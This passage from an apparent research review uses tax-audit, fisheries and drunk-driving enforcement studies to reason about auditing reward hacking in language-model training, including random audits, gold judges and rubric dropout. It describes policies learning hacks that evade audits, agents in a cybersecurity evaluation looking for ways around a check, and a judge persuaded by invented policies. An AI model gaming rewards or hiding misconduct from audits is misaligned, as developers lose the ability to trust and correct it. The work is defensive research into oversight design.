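*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a classifier that learns from a stream of applicants. When the current rule is hidden, applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts for γ times as much as the one after it. Hiding the rule can multiply the number of mistakes by roughly 1 ÷ (1 − γ) compared with publishing it, which is 10 times as many when γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the number of different original profiles that applicants can alter to look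 the same. An applicant who misjudges the rule may change a profile for no benefit, which makes the original profile harder to infer.

In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) examine when to reveal a randomly drawn rule to applicants. They count the mistakes a learning classifier makes beyond those of the best fixed rule. If applicants see the drawn rule before they respond, the best method keeps these extra mistakes proportional to the square root of the number of applicants, so four times as many applicants means twice as many extra mistakes. Earlier work by Ahmadi and colleagues shows that if applicants know only the odds, the extra mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of applicants.

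Revealing the draw is therefore better in this setting, whereas deterrence by audit requires hiding it. Hutton and colleagues also show that when some fixed rule would make no mistakes, randomizing doesn't improve the worst case over a long enough sequence. All these results are worst-case guarantees for a classifier that receives only altered profiles.

A policy in training resembles the applicants that Shao and colleagues describe, because its current behavior reflects rewards accumulated over many past steps. However, a judge sees the whole response and has no hidden original profile to recover, so the multiplier for similar-looking profiles has no obvious counterpart. The lag still matters, because the policy will probably follow the old rubric for a while after a developer changes it.

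### Which assumptions fit a trained policy

Ederer and colleagues' argument depends on risk aversion, but a policy trained on average reward is risk-neutral. It corresponds to the worker in the top row of their table, who does only the easier task. Even a risk-averse policy might not spread its effort, because rubric criteria are usually pass or fail. Effort on such a criterion changes only the chance of passing, as in an older model by MacDonald and Marx. Ederer and colleagues point out that hiding the weights in that model wouldn't balance even a risk-averse worker's effort.

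A developer could make the policy act as if it were risk-averse by changing the reward formula, which would make the lottery unnecessary. Suppose two criteria are worth up to 10 points each. One answer scores 10 and 0, and another scores 5 and 5. Adding the points gives both answers the same total. Adding the square roots gives 3.2 for the lopsided answer and 4.5 for the balanced one, with no random draw. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated announced contract could match the lottery's incentives at lower cost. They exclude such contracts because people find them hard to understand, but that reason doesn't apply to a training program.

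Lazear's argument assumes only that learning each topic takes effort, not that agents are risk-averse. A policy doesn't dislike effort, but training imposes limits that have a similar effect. If response length is capped, words used for one criterion can't be used for another, and a small model may not be able to learn every habit that a long rubric rewards.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model also acts as a cost, and a calculation shows how closely it can reproduce Lazear's result. If the program doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and training continues until the policy has found the best balance between reward and drift, the odds that a response shows some habit become

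new odds = starting odds × exp(average reward for the habit ÷ strength of the drift penalty)

Suppose 100 criteria each require a separate habit, and each habit initially appears in 1 percent of responses. The evaluator can check only 10 criteria per response, and the response earns a point for each of those it satisfies. The table shows how many of the 100 criteria the average response ends up satisfying.

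| Strength of drift penalty | Evaluator always checks the same 10 | Evaluator draws 10 of the 100 each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 10.9 | 99.6 |

Under the weaker drift penalty, the policy learns nearly all the habits that the randomly drawn criteria reward, but under the stronger one, the reward for each habit is too small to change the policy much, as with students who face a hidden exam on hard material. A developer who randomizes criteria may therefore need to weaken the penalty, although this also allows more hacking.

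If the evaluator can check all 100 criteria, as the judge in *Rubric Dropout* does, drawing a random subset doesn't widen coverage, so any benefit must come from something else.

Drawing criteria at random weakens the reward for honest habits as much as the reward for tricks. It therefore favors honest work only when one real improvement satisfies many criteria, as when strong candidates could cover both interview topics with little effort.

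Suppose that reading the question more carefully satisfies all 100 criteria. This earns 10 points per response whether the evaluator checks a fixed 10 criteria or draws 10 at random. A trick that falsely satisfies one criterion earns 1 point if that criterion is among the fixed 10, but only 0.1 points on average if the 10 are drawn at random. The real improvement is therefore worth 10 times as much as the trick under the fixed evaluator and 100 times as much under the random one. A trick that works on many criteria, such as confident phrasing that a judge mistakes for accuracy, keeps much more of its value under random selection.

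## What tax audits show about probability, penalties and uncertainty

A tax agency can threaten some people with an audit, leave others alone and compare what the two groups pay. These experiments provide some of the best field evidence on how audits deter. They show that people usually pay more when they expect an audit. It is less clear that people weigh the probability and the penalty as economic theory assumes.

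### Probability and punishment as substitutes

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats an offense as a gamble. The offender has an income of Y if they escape conviction and Y − f if they don't, where f is the fine or the money value of another punishment. If the probability of conviction is *p*, the gamble is worth

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

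where U measures how much the person values each income. People offend when this is more than they could get from honest activities.

Suppose someone with an honest income of 100 could gain 10 by breaking the law. One government catches half of all offenders and fines them 20, while another catches one in ten and fines them 100. The expected fine is 10 in both cases, but people with different attitudes to risk respond to the two threats differently. The table shows the certain income that each person would find as attractive as offending. A value below 100 means that the threat deters that person.

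| Enforcement | Risk-neutral person | Person who dislikes risk | Person who likes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a fine of 20 | 100 | 99.5 | 100.5 |
| 10% chance of a fine of 100 | 100 | 86.5 | 104.4 |

(The person who dislikes risk values income by its logarithm, and the one who likes risk by its square.)

Rare, heavy fines deter risk-averse people but encourage risk-seekers. Risk-neutral people respond to them as they would to frequent, light fines that cost the same on average. A government facing such people should therefore catch very few offenders and fine them enormously, which saves money on police and courts. Becker thinks this saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with little chance of capture. But he notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is too severe.

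Judges have long believed that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's theory, this can be true only if offenders like risk, and he cites estimates for seven felonies that usually support the judges' belief. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) also found more evidence that certainty deters, specifically the certainty of getting caught, and little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences does.

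Besides a taste for risk, this could also be because the last years of a long sentence are far in the future and many offenders don't know what sentence they face. Neither applies to a penalty that a training program immediately subtracts from a reward, so the evidence on prison terms is a poor guide to how large that penalty should be.

### Why the standard model predicts so much evasion

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's approach to taxes in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972). In their model, a taxpayer knows their true income and chooses how much to declare, facing a fixed probability of an audit that would reveal the full amount. *An Evasive Topic*, a review of later theory, still starts from this model.

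The risk-neutral case is simple. Someone who hides 1 in tax keeps it if no audit occurs. If the tax office does audit, the evader repays the 1 and also owes a penalty. When the penalty equals the hidden tax, the evader ends up 1 worse off than an honest taxpayer. The average gain is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1 = 1 − 2p

so evasion stops paying only when the audit probability reaches one half. The formula from the inspection game gives the same answer, since a gain of 1 and a penalty of 1 make 1 ÷ (1 + 1). With a penalty of half the hidden tax, the office would have to audit two returns in three. To make audits of one return in a hundred sufficient, it would need a penalty of 99 times the tax.

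Risk aversion changes this less than one might expect. Suppose a taxpayer earns 100 and owes 30, and the penalty again equals the hidden tax. The table compares a risk-neutral taxpayer with one whose utility is the logarithm of income.

| Audit probability | Tax the risk-neutral taxpayer hides | Tax the risk-averse taxpayer hides |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 30 |
| 30% | 30 | 28 |
| 40% | 30 | 14 |
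| 45% | 30 | 7 |
| Just over 50% | 0 | 0 |

Both taxpayers in the table start to evade at the same audit probability, because even a cautious person gains from a very small gamble with a positive average payoff. Caution affects only how much they hide. Real tax offices audit few people closely in any year, and at an audit rate of 1 percent both taxpayers hide everything. The cautious taxpayer scores 1 on the usual scale of risk aversion. Someone would have to score about 54 to hide only a tenth of the tax at that rate, far more caution than people show in other decisions.

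Most people in rich countries nevertheless pay most of what they owe. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, found that the main reason is that employers, banks and other third parties report most income directly to the government. Their Danish experiment began with thorough audits of a random half of its sample. Third parties report 95 percent of Danish income, and taxpayers evaded tax on only 0.3 percent of that income. For income that only the taxpayer reported, the rate was 37 percent. These figures imply that about 2 percent of all income escaped tax.

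The audit rate is therefore a poor measure of the chance of getting caught. A computer compares every tax return with employers' reports, so a worker who omits a salary will almost certainly be caught even if no auditor opens the file. If this matching catches 95 percent of hidden salaries, evading 1 unit of tax loses 0.9 units on average. If the only risk were a 1 percent chance of an audit, it would gain 0.98 units on average. *From the Lab to the Field* (2016), a review of tax experiments, points out that many employees have even less opportunity to evade because their employers withhold the tax from their wages.

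NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary for general readers, concludes that low evasion is due more to this flow of information than to moral reluctance. A developer can copy the arrangement where an independent record exists. If an agent claims that it ran the tests and they passed, a program can compare the claim with a log that the agent can't edit. The comparison takes so little computation that the developer can run it on every response and save random audits, which take more resources, for claims that no record covers.

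### Uncertainty about the audit

In Allingham and Sandmo's model, taxpayers are uncertain only about whether they will be audited. Suzanne Scotchmer and Joel Slemrod, in *Randomness in Tax Enforcement* (1989), added uncertainty about the audit's result, because tax law is often vague and two auditors may assess the same person differently. They found that more randomness of this kind typically leads people to report more income.

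The risk-averse taxpayer from the table shows why. At an audit probability of 40 percent, this person hides 14 if every auditor would assess the tax at 30. If half of the auditors would instead assess it at 24 and half at 36, the average is unchanged, but the taxpayer hides only about 12.5. A strict auditor would leave them with less money than an assessment of 30 would, and each additional loss hurts more when they have less, so they hide less to limit what they could lose.

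The effect is small here, and it disappears for a risk-neutral taxpayer, who still hides the full 30 because the average result of an audit is the same. The uncertainty also harms honest people. Someone who reports the correct 30 and meets a strict auditor must pay another 6 in tax and a penalty of 6. Noise in a gold judge could likewise harm honest responses without deterring a policy that responds only to average reward.

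A taxpayer may also not know how likely an audit is. Economists call such an unknown probability ambiguous, and some people dislike ambiguity more than they dislike ordinary risk. In *Ambiguity about Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare* (2005), Arthur Snow and Ronald Warren found that greater ambiguity makes these people comply more and makes people who like ambiguity comply less.

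Suppose the risk-averse taxpayer thinks the audit probability is equally likely to be 10 or 50 percent. If they use the average of 30 percent, they hide 28, as they would if the office had announced that rate. If the ambiguity worries them enough that they act as though the probability were 40 percent, they hide 14. An optimist who acts as though it were 20 percent hides the full 30. Keeping the audit rate secret can therefore increase the total amount hidden if enough taxpayers are optimists.

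A policy trained on average reward doesn't react to an uncertain audit rate with worry or hope, as a taxpayer might. An equal mix of steps with 10 and 50 percent audit rates therefore deters it no more than a constant 30 percent rate, provided that it can't tell the steps apart.

### Threat letters in Minnesota

In January 1995, the Minnesota Department of Revenue told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers by letter that it would examine their upcoming state and federal returns, and might review earlier ones if it found irregularities (Coleman, 1996, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*). A control group of about 3,450 people received no letter. The department compared how reported income and tax changed from the previous year in each group.

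The experiment deliberately included more people who had business or farm income and paid estimated tax in advance, since nobody withholds tax from most of that income. The table shows how the letter changed the averages relative to the control group.

| Group | Reported income | State tax |
|---|---|---|
| Low and middle incomes (up to $100,000) | +$1,131 | +$87 |
| The same, adjusted to match the population | +$573 | +$41 |
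| With more opportunity to evade | +$2,004 | +$186 |
| With less opportunity to evade | +$670 | +$36 |
| High incomes (over $100,000) | −$1,945 | −$288 |

The first row's increase in tax was about 6 percent and is unlikely to be due to chance. The adjusted figure of $41 is less certain. A more precise measure, the balance still due when people filed, rose by a statistically significant $51 after the same adjustment. Among people whose income gave them more opportunity to evade, the tax increase was close to 10 percent. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (2001), in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, found no statistically significant effect among people without such income. This fits the Danish evidence, since a threat can't have much effect on people who have little chance to cheat.

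Coleman also searched for the groups that reacted most strongly. The largest increase was $736, among middle-income business owners and farmers with large deductions and a fairly small balance or refund the year before. Such a search tends to pick groups in which chance exaggerated the effect, as Coleman acknowledges, so another experiment would probably find a smaller increase. A real response is more believable, though, because about half of the extra money arrived as estimated payments. Some of it probably came after the official deadline but before people filed, when paying could still reduce a penalty for late payment.

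The results for high earners are harder to interpret. Their average tax fell by $288, but the standard error, which measures how much the figure might vary by chance, was $2,482. A test less sensitive to a few very large incomes did show a decline. Coleman describes a mixed reaction with little net effect on taxes, while Blumenthal and colleagues write that the group's reported tax fell sharply.

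An earlier version of their paper, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), suggests that wealthy people may see an audit as a negotiation. If an auditor is unlikely to find everything and may settle for less than the full amount, a low figure on the return is a good opening offer. This explanation is plausible, although the researchers didn't observe any bargaining in their experiment. It would also apply to audits by a judge that a policy can persuade, such as the gold judge that accepted invented usage policies in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

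The Minnesota letters were sent to taxpayers chosen at random, but recipients then knew that an examination was coming. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of a high probability of inspection, but poor evidence about the effect of unpredictability. The control group also was not told that they were safe. In a laboratory experiment where participants learned who would be audited, those selected complied more, but the others complied less, and total compliance fell.

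### Letters that state a probability

The Danish experiment comes closer to testing how people respond to odds. Kleven and colleagues drew a sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers, and the tax agency audited half of them in the first year. The next year, the agency sent threat letters to randomly selected people in both halves, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50 percent chance of an audit.

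The letters significantly raised the income that people reported themselves, and the effect was larger when the stated probability of an audit was higher. Allingham and Sandmo's model predicts this once it accounts for which income third parties report. Kleven and colleagues also found that higher tax rates increased evasion only slightly.

Businesses in Uruguay behaved differently. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023), Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues worked with the tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms, which paid more than $200 million a year in taxes. Some letters contained ordinary tax information. Others also gave the probability of an audit and the usual penalty, with figures that varied at random between firms. A separate group received a direct threat of an audit, with a probability of either 25 or 50 percent.

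Firms that received letters about audits paid more tax, but those told of higher probabilities or penalties didn't pay noticeably more than those told of lower ones. Before the letters arrived, many firms had overestimated their chance of being audited. Accurate figures should have led them to pay less, yet they paid more. Bergolo and colleagues conclude that firms react to the mention of an audit much as birds react to a scarecrow, out of fear and without carefully weighing the odds.

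The two experiments don't directly contradict each other. The Danish experiment compared the threat of a possible audit with that of a certain one, whereas no threat in Uruguay made an audit certain. People may notice when an audit becomes certain but ignore the difference between a 25 and a 50 percent chance. One experiment also studied individuals and the other firms, so differences in record-keeping and advice could matter.

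Letters can change what people report for reasons other than the threat of an audit. Minnesota sent 20,000 people a message that most taxpayers are honest, and their reported income and tax rose modestly. Another 20,000 received a message about the schools and health care their taxes pay for, which had no clear effect. Coleman notes that some recipients may have taken either message as a hint of an audit. The experiment also included a plain letter with telephone numbers, to test whether any mail from the tax office would change what people reported, but only 600 people received it, too few to tell.

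*Indirect effects of simplified tax communications on compliance* (Celik Katreniak, Cingl and Lorko, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that varied the language and layout of letters from a tax authority. Simpler letters improved people's understanding of their obligations. A weak response to stated odds may therefore mean that readers didn't understand the odds, or that they were frightened and ignored them.

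### What people do after an audit

Experiencing an audit can change how people behave later. In Denmark, people audited in the first year reported substantially more of their own income in the second. Kleven and colleagues infer that these taxpayers came to think they were more likely to get caught.

*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Arun Advani, William Elming and Jonathan Shaw, 2023) examines more than 53,000 British tax returns in a random audit program. Audits raised the tax people reported for at least five years, and the extra revenue from those years exceeded what the audits recovered directly. The effect appeared among people whose audits found errors. It lasted longer for stable kinds of income, probably because a sudden fall in pension or rental income looks more suspicious than a fall in business profits.

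Laboratory participants often cheat more immediately after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed no second shell would land in the same place. If each audit is drawn independently, it is a mistake to think that one makes the next less likely. Some participants may instead be trying to win back the fine. When the number of checks is fixed, as in Dresher's game, cheating more after a check is sensible because one fewer remains.

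Audit quality helps explain why being audited sometimes deters evasion and sometimes doesn't. In a laboratory experiment, Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* varied the share of undeclared income that audits detected. Effective audits raised later compliance and ineffective ones lowered it. Participants who had been fairly compliant beforehand reacted most strongly. Someone who hides income and passes an audit learns that audits aren't much of a danger. This effect is harder to measure in the field, because when an auditor finds nothing, the taxpayer may have been honest or the auditor may have missed hidden income.

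### Fear and experience in training

A taxpayer who reads about a 1 percent audit rate can change a return before ever being audited. A policy at the start of training has had no such warning, so when audits are rare, its hacks can become well established before the first penalty.

The evidence on past audits is therefore a better guide to training than the evidence on letters, because a policy also learns from penalties it has received. But an audited taxpayer remembers the audit and reasons about what it means for next year, while an update only makes the penalized response and others like it less likely. The bomb-crater effect, in which taxpayers assume that a second audit won't follow the first, has no obvious counterpart when each response is scored separately. Ineffective audits do have a counterpart, because a hack that the gold judge misses gets a high reward, and the update makes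 it more common.

A developer also can't deter a risk-neutral policy with vague threats alone, because the policy has no fear. If it ignores a warning and keeps its reward, training makes it more likely to ignore the warning again. Constant warnings with almost no audits would therefore fail in training, although the result for Uruguay might suggest that approach, since the firms paid little attention to the stated odds. Training runs can directly test whether frequent audits with mild penalties work better than rare audits with severe ones, without relying on evidence about how prison sentences affect people.

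Language models can, however, read a warning, and what they have already learned about inspections may affect their response. For example, the agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation expected a check and looked for ways around it. An announced audit can thus change an experienced agent's behavior before any penalty, but it may lead the agent to hide misconduct more effectively instead of improving its work.

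## Field experiments on predictable and unpredictable enforcement

Most tax experiments vary how likely people think an audit is. An experiment in Chilean fish markets and another on roads in the Indian state of Rajasthan also varied how easily people could predict where or when checks would happen. Unpredictable checks worked better in both. But when the budget is fixed, announcing checks can sometimes work better.

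### Illegal fish in Chile

Overfishing has reduced the Pacific hake population to 18 percent of its sustainable level. Chile bans catching and selling hake every September, when it reproduces, but many vendors sell it anyway. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2019) reports a field experiment conducted with the national fisheries agency during the 2015 ban. When inspectors found illegal hake, they confiscated it and fined the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings.

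Vendors travel in groups between several street markets, usually setting up in each one twice a week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 such groups to inspections. Inspectors visited 39 of the 83 on a regular schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at nine. They visited the other 44 on randomly varying days, but the number of visits per week stayed the same. The researchers also varied frequency, with one visit a week for 49 groups and two for 34. Some randomly chosen neighborhoods received letters, flyers and posters asking people not to buy hake in September.

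In inspectors' records, a vendor who hides fish well looks the same as one who has stopped selling it, so the researchers hired 29 mystery shoppers to ask for hake even when none was on display. The shoppers were mostly women in their forties who looked like typical customers. The shoppers didn't know which markets were getting inspections, and the researchers never told the agency which vendors had sold them fish.

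The table shows the additional drop in the share of stalls selling hake, compared with markets that had neither inspections nor the information campaign. The middle column includes only fresh hake on open display, and the next column adds hidden and supposedly frozen hake.

| Intervention | Openly displayed hake (percentage points) | Hake in any form (percentage points) | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|
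| Predictable visits | −9 | −6 | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable visits | −24 | −19 | $4.51 |
| Two visits a week | −6 | −7 | $17.79 |
| One visit a week | −20 | −16 | $4.13 |
| Information campaign only | −12 | −13 | $4.98 |

The effect of predictable visits is too small to distinguish from zero. Unpredictable visits reduced total hake sales clearly more, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than 4 percent of the time if predictability made no difference. Unpredictable visits cost the agency 10 percent more, because inspectors had to be on call for longer, but by the researchers' estimate they saved about three times as many fish.

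Inspections also reduced the number of fish stalls. Some vendors who would have sold hake probably stayed home, in which case these figures understate the effect. Fishermen who supplied inspected markets were more likely to report lower earnings than the year before, so the inspections seem to have affected them too.

### What frequent visits taught vendors

Some vendors moved their hake to a cooler behind the price board. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors seldom fined vendors who made this claim. Stalls without freezers were at least as likely as stalls with them to sell hake as frozen, and many vendors told the mystery shoppers that it was actually fresh.

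These tricks spread during September. Among vendors selling hake, 1.5 percent sold it as frozen at the start of the month and 71 percent did in the last week. In markets with predictable visits, the share of all stalls selling "frozen" hake rose from 7.2 percent in the first half of the month to 10 percent in the second. No vendors more than 10 kilometers from an inspected market used either trick, but about 4 percent of closer vendors did, which suggests that news of the inspections traveled.

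Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak expected that a second weekly visit would stop vendors from moving their hake sales to another market day, but sales fell less in markets visited twice a week than in those visited once. To explain this, they draw on Deniz Okat's theory that each audit gives people another chance to learn the audit method's weaknesses, so less frequent inspections give them fewer chances.

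The supplier example from inspection games shows how this can outweigh the extra deterrence. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, cheating has no expected benefit once the chance of detection reaches 20 percent. If the inspector checks 25 percent of items and finds every violation in them, the supplier loses 0.25 on average by cheating. Suppose that when the inspector checks 50 percent of items, the supplier learns to hide 70 percent of violations. The chance of detection is then only 15 percent, and the supplier gains 0.25 on average by cheating.

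The evidence that visit frequency mattered in Chile is weaker than the evidence that predictability did. If frequency made no difference, a gap between one and two visits as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time for openly displayed hake and 28 percent of the time for hake in any form. Hiding hake was also about 3.5 times as common with frequent, predictable visits as under any other plan. Frequent visits on random days didn't produce the same increase, so vendors may have learned mainly when to expect an inspector.

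The information campaign was about two thirds as effective as unpredictable visits, at nearly the same cost per fish saved, and no vendor in markets that had only the campaign hid or "froze" hake. Vendors can hide fish from an inspector in a cooler, but that doesn't help them sell it to customers who have decided not to buy it. The government later expanded the campaign instead of the inspections. The closest equivalent in training is to correct a rubric so that a hack no longer earns points, since hiding the hack would then not increase the policy's reward.

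### Drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a crackdown on drunk driving that the researchers organized with the Rajasthan state police in 2010 and 2011. Breathalyzer tests had hardly ever been used there before. Police chiefs ranked the three best places in their area to catch drunk drivers. At 75 police stations, officers always set up their checkpoint at the top-ranked place, on the best day of the week. At 72 others, they moved among all three places on random days. Another 76 stations had no crackdown. Checkpoints operated from seven to ten in the evening, one to three times a week, for one to three months.

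During the crackdown and the 90 days after it, night accidents fell by 35 percent and night deaths by 36 percent in areas with rotating checkpoints, relative to areas with no crackdown. The estimates for fixed checkpoints were smaller and not statistically significant. (The paper's abstract gives reductions of 17 and 25 percent for rotating checkpoints, but the main text gives these as averages for both kinds.) The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that supported the trial, therefore slightly overstates the evidence by attributing both reductions entirely to the rotating checkpoints.

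Some drivers may also have started their trips earlier. In areas with rotating checkpoints, daytime accidents rose by about half as much as night accidents fell, though the increase could easily be due to chance.

Drivers apparently learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. On average, police caught 1.3 drunk drivers per checkpoint. This number fell by about 0.1 with each week of the crackdown at fixed checkpoints but hardly changed at rotating ones. Accident records, which cover every road in the area, show no clear improvement where checkpoints were fixed. Without those records, police might have taken the drop in drivers caught as a sign that fixed checkpoints were reducing drunk driving.

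The week after the crackdown, the researchers asked every station to hold one more checkpoint, at the second-best place. Police caught 63 percent fewer drunk drivers there in areas with rotating checkpoints than in areas with no crackdown. They also caught 32 percent fewer in areas with fixed checkpoints, although one might expect drivers avoiding the best place to have switched to this road. The 32 percent figure is imprecise, and only about 60 percent of stations held the final checkpoint.

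Banerjee and colleagues explain the pattern with a bandit model, in which drivers learn about a road only by using it, as a gambler learns about a slot machine only by playing it. They estimate that drivers who knew of a crackdown expected a checkpoint 12 percent of the time on the second road and 6 percent of the time on the third. Many therefore avoided the second road without seeing police there. These drivers soon tried the third road, where stations with fixed checkpoints never sent officers, and learned that it was safe.

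The experiment doesn't isolate unpredictability as well as the Chilean one, because the rotating checkpoints also covered three roads instead of one. Covering three roads on a published schedule might also have helped, but drivers could then have avoided whichever road had the checkpoint that night. As in Lazear's exams, a few checks can affect behavior in many places if they are chosen at random and not announced.

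### When to announce a crackdown

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd argue in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010) that police with limited resources may reduce crime more by concentrating those resources in short bursts. An earlier version, *Estimating Deterrence Effects Using Random Crackdowns* (2004), specifies that the police announce these crackdowns in advance.

Suppose that police can stop at most 10 percent of speeding drivers on average. Half of all drivers obey the limit if their chance of being stopped for speeding is at least 5 percent, and the rest obey only if it is at least 20 percent.

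| Police plan | Average share of drivers who obey |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of a stop every day | 50% |
| 20% on one day in three and 5% on other days, announced | 67% |
| The same plan, with the crackdown days kept secret | 50% |

All three plans use the same resources. When the crackdown days are secret, drivers respond to the average chance of 10 percent, which deters only the more cautious half. When the crackdown is announced, the bolder drivers know the chance is high enough to deter them too. This works because raising the chance from 5 to 10 percent deters no additional drivers, while raising it from 5 to 20 percent deters the other half. If each increase in policing deterred fewer additional drivers than the last, an even level would be better.

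In the inspection game, by contrast, a clue about which items the inspector would check made cheating profitable. The average checking rate was just high enough to deter the supplier, so it paid to cheat on any item the supplier knew was less likely than average to be checked. Announcing where checks will be concentrated helps only if the average rate is too low to deter everyone.

It also helps only if offenders can't easily shift to another time or place. Drivers in the example could cancel the benefit by postponing their trips until the crackdown ends, and drivers in Rajasthan could do so by switching roads. Eeckhout and colleagues found support for several implications of their theory in Belgian police data on traffic, but the randomized experiments in Chile and Rajasthan provide stronger evidence about how people respond to a change in enforcement.

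Police can also announce that a crackdown has begun without revealing where each checkpoint will be. Banerjee and colleagues simulated this with their model, allowing 20 checkpoints on randomly chosen nights over at most 120 days. The table shows the best enforcement plan when drivers have the beliefs estimated in Rajasthan and when they already have accurate beliefs about the length and intensity of crackdowns.

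| Drivers' beliefs | Start announced? | Best length | Checkpoints on the best road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in Rajasthan | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated in Rajasthan | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Accurate | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Accurate | Yes | More than 22 days | 5% to 95% | 100% |

Announcing the start helps in both cases, because drivers don't have to meet a checkpoint before they change their behavior. Once drivers know what to expect, a short, concentrated crackdown is the best unannounced plan, as the theory of Eeckhout and colleagues suggests. Even then, the police must put some checkpoints on the other roads, or drivers will switch to those roads.

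The high percentages in the last two rows are less reliable than they look. They depend on an estimate that drivers dislike meeting a checkpoint far more than they care about driving drunk, and the standard error of that estimate is almost as large as the estimate. The inspector's commitment problem also arises here. Banerjee and colleagues note that police might be tempted to announce crackdowns and never carry them out, which drivers would come to expect.

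Announced crackdowns are a poor fit for developers. If a developer marked some prompts as subject to audit, the policy might learn to stop hacking only on those prompts. Such a policy would be of little use after training, whereas a crackdown on speeding saves lives on the days it runs, even if people speed on other days.

### Hidden monitoring in the laboratory

In Calford and DeAngelo (2022), *Ambiguity and enforcement*, 182 students at Purdue University played a game about monitoring two roads. The instructions called the players workers and supervisors, so that feelings about breaking the law wouldn't affect their choices, but the researchers describe them as drivers and police officers. An officer chose how closely to monitor each road. The driver always saw the total amount of monitoring, and the officer could usually decide whether to reveal how it was divided. The driver then sped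 on one road or obeyed the limit.

In one version, speeding earned a driver 90 points minus one point for each percentage point of monitoring on that road, while obeying earned 50, so speeding earned more on a road with monitoring below 40 percent. The table shows how many drivers would obey according to the equation that Calford and DeAngelo fitted to the choices in this version. When the division of monitoring between the two roads is hidden, the monitoring level is their average.

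| Monitoring per road | Drivers who obey if the officer reveals the division | Drivers who obey if it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Fewer than 1% | 25% |
| 50% | More than 99% | 68% |

Keeping the division of monitoring between the two roads secret deterred some drivers when monitoring was too weak to deter them openly. But when monitoring was strong enough, secrecy encouraged some drivers to speed in the hope that they had picked the less monitored road. Officers who wanted to prevent speeding therefore did better to monitor both roads at a little over 40 percent and tell drivers. These officers revealed the division 74 percent of the time.

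Other officers earned money from catching speeders. They also did better by revealing the division, because drivers were more willing to speed under moderate monitoring when they knew exactly how much there was. These officers revealed it about two thirds of the time. An inspector who publishes a schedule therefore does not always want people to obey.

The drivers may dislike uncertainty when they expect to gain from speeding and seek it when they expect to lose, or some drivers may like uncertainty while others dislike it. Neither explanation applies to a policy trained on average reward. The calculation for covering both roads still applies, because a developer who can audit every kind of hack often enough to make it unprofitable doesn't need to keep the audit rates secret.

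### Separating measurement from enforcement

In Chile, inspections without the information campaign had an effect of 18 percentage points on openly displayed hake but only 13 on hake in any form, and the smaller effect was not statistically significant. In Rajasthan, arrests at fixed checkpoints fell without a clear fall in accidents. Researchers could detect these discrepancies because both experiments measured success separately from the checks.

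Developers have the same problem with audits. If the share of responses that fail an audit falls during training, the policy may be hacking less, or it may have learned hacks that the audit misses. To tell which, the developer needs another check that never affects the reward, such as the answer checker that Lyu and colleagues used to track real accuracy. That check also has to look for different things than the audit does. The mystery shoppers found hidden hake because they asked for it. A second team of ordinary inspectors would probably have missed it too.

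Such a check can lose its independence even if the policy never sees it. If a developer repeatedly adjusts the rewards until the separate score improves, or keeps only the training runs that score well on it, the selected policies may exploit the errors in that score too. Similarly, if the fisheries agency had used the mystery shoppers' reports to fine vendors, the vendors would soon have become suspicious of unfamiliar customers, and the reports could have stopped being a reliable measure.

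Another drawback of audits is that they reveal what auditors overlook. Random selection hides only when the next audit will come. Training reinforces a hack that passes an audit, so adding audits with the same blind spot won't stop it. A developer who finds such a hack should fix the audit before paying for more, just as the Chilean agency might have gained more from fining vendors for "frozen" hake than from a second weekly visit.

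## Sampling rubrics and judges during training

Every inspection in Chile and Rajasthan cost money, so inspectors had to choose where to go. A judge, by contrast, can score a whole rubric in one call, and a developer can then vary which scores count at no extra cost. Rubric dropout selects those scores at random at every training step. In the runs by Yang and colleagues, policies trained with dropout usually gave better answers late in training than policies trained without it, although their answers still got worse after an early peak. There is much less evidence on choosing the judge at random.

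### How rubric dropout works

The idea comes from neuron dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the parts don't come to rely on each other. The method's only setting, *f*, is the share of criteria to drop.

1. For each prompt at each training step, the program drops a random share *f* of the criteria but always keeps at least three.
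2. The judge marks every response on the whole rubric, as usual.
3. Each response's reward is the weight of the kept criteria it satisfies, divided by the total weight of the kept criteria. All responses to the prompt use the same draw.
4. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages and updates the policy. The program draws again at the next step.

Evaluation always uses the full rubric, and the developer can also log the full score during training.

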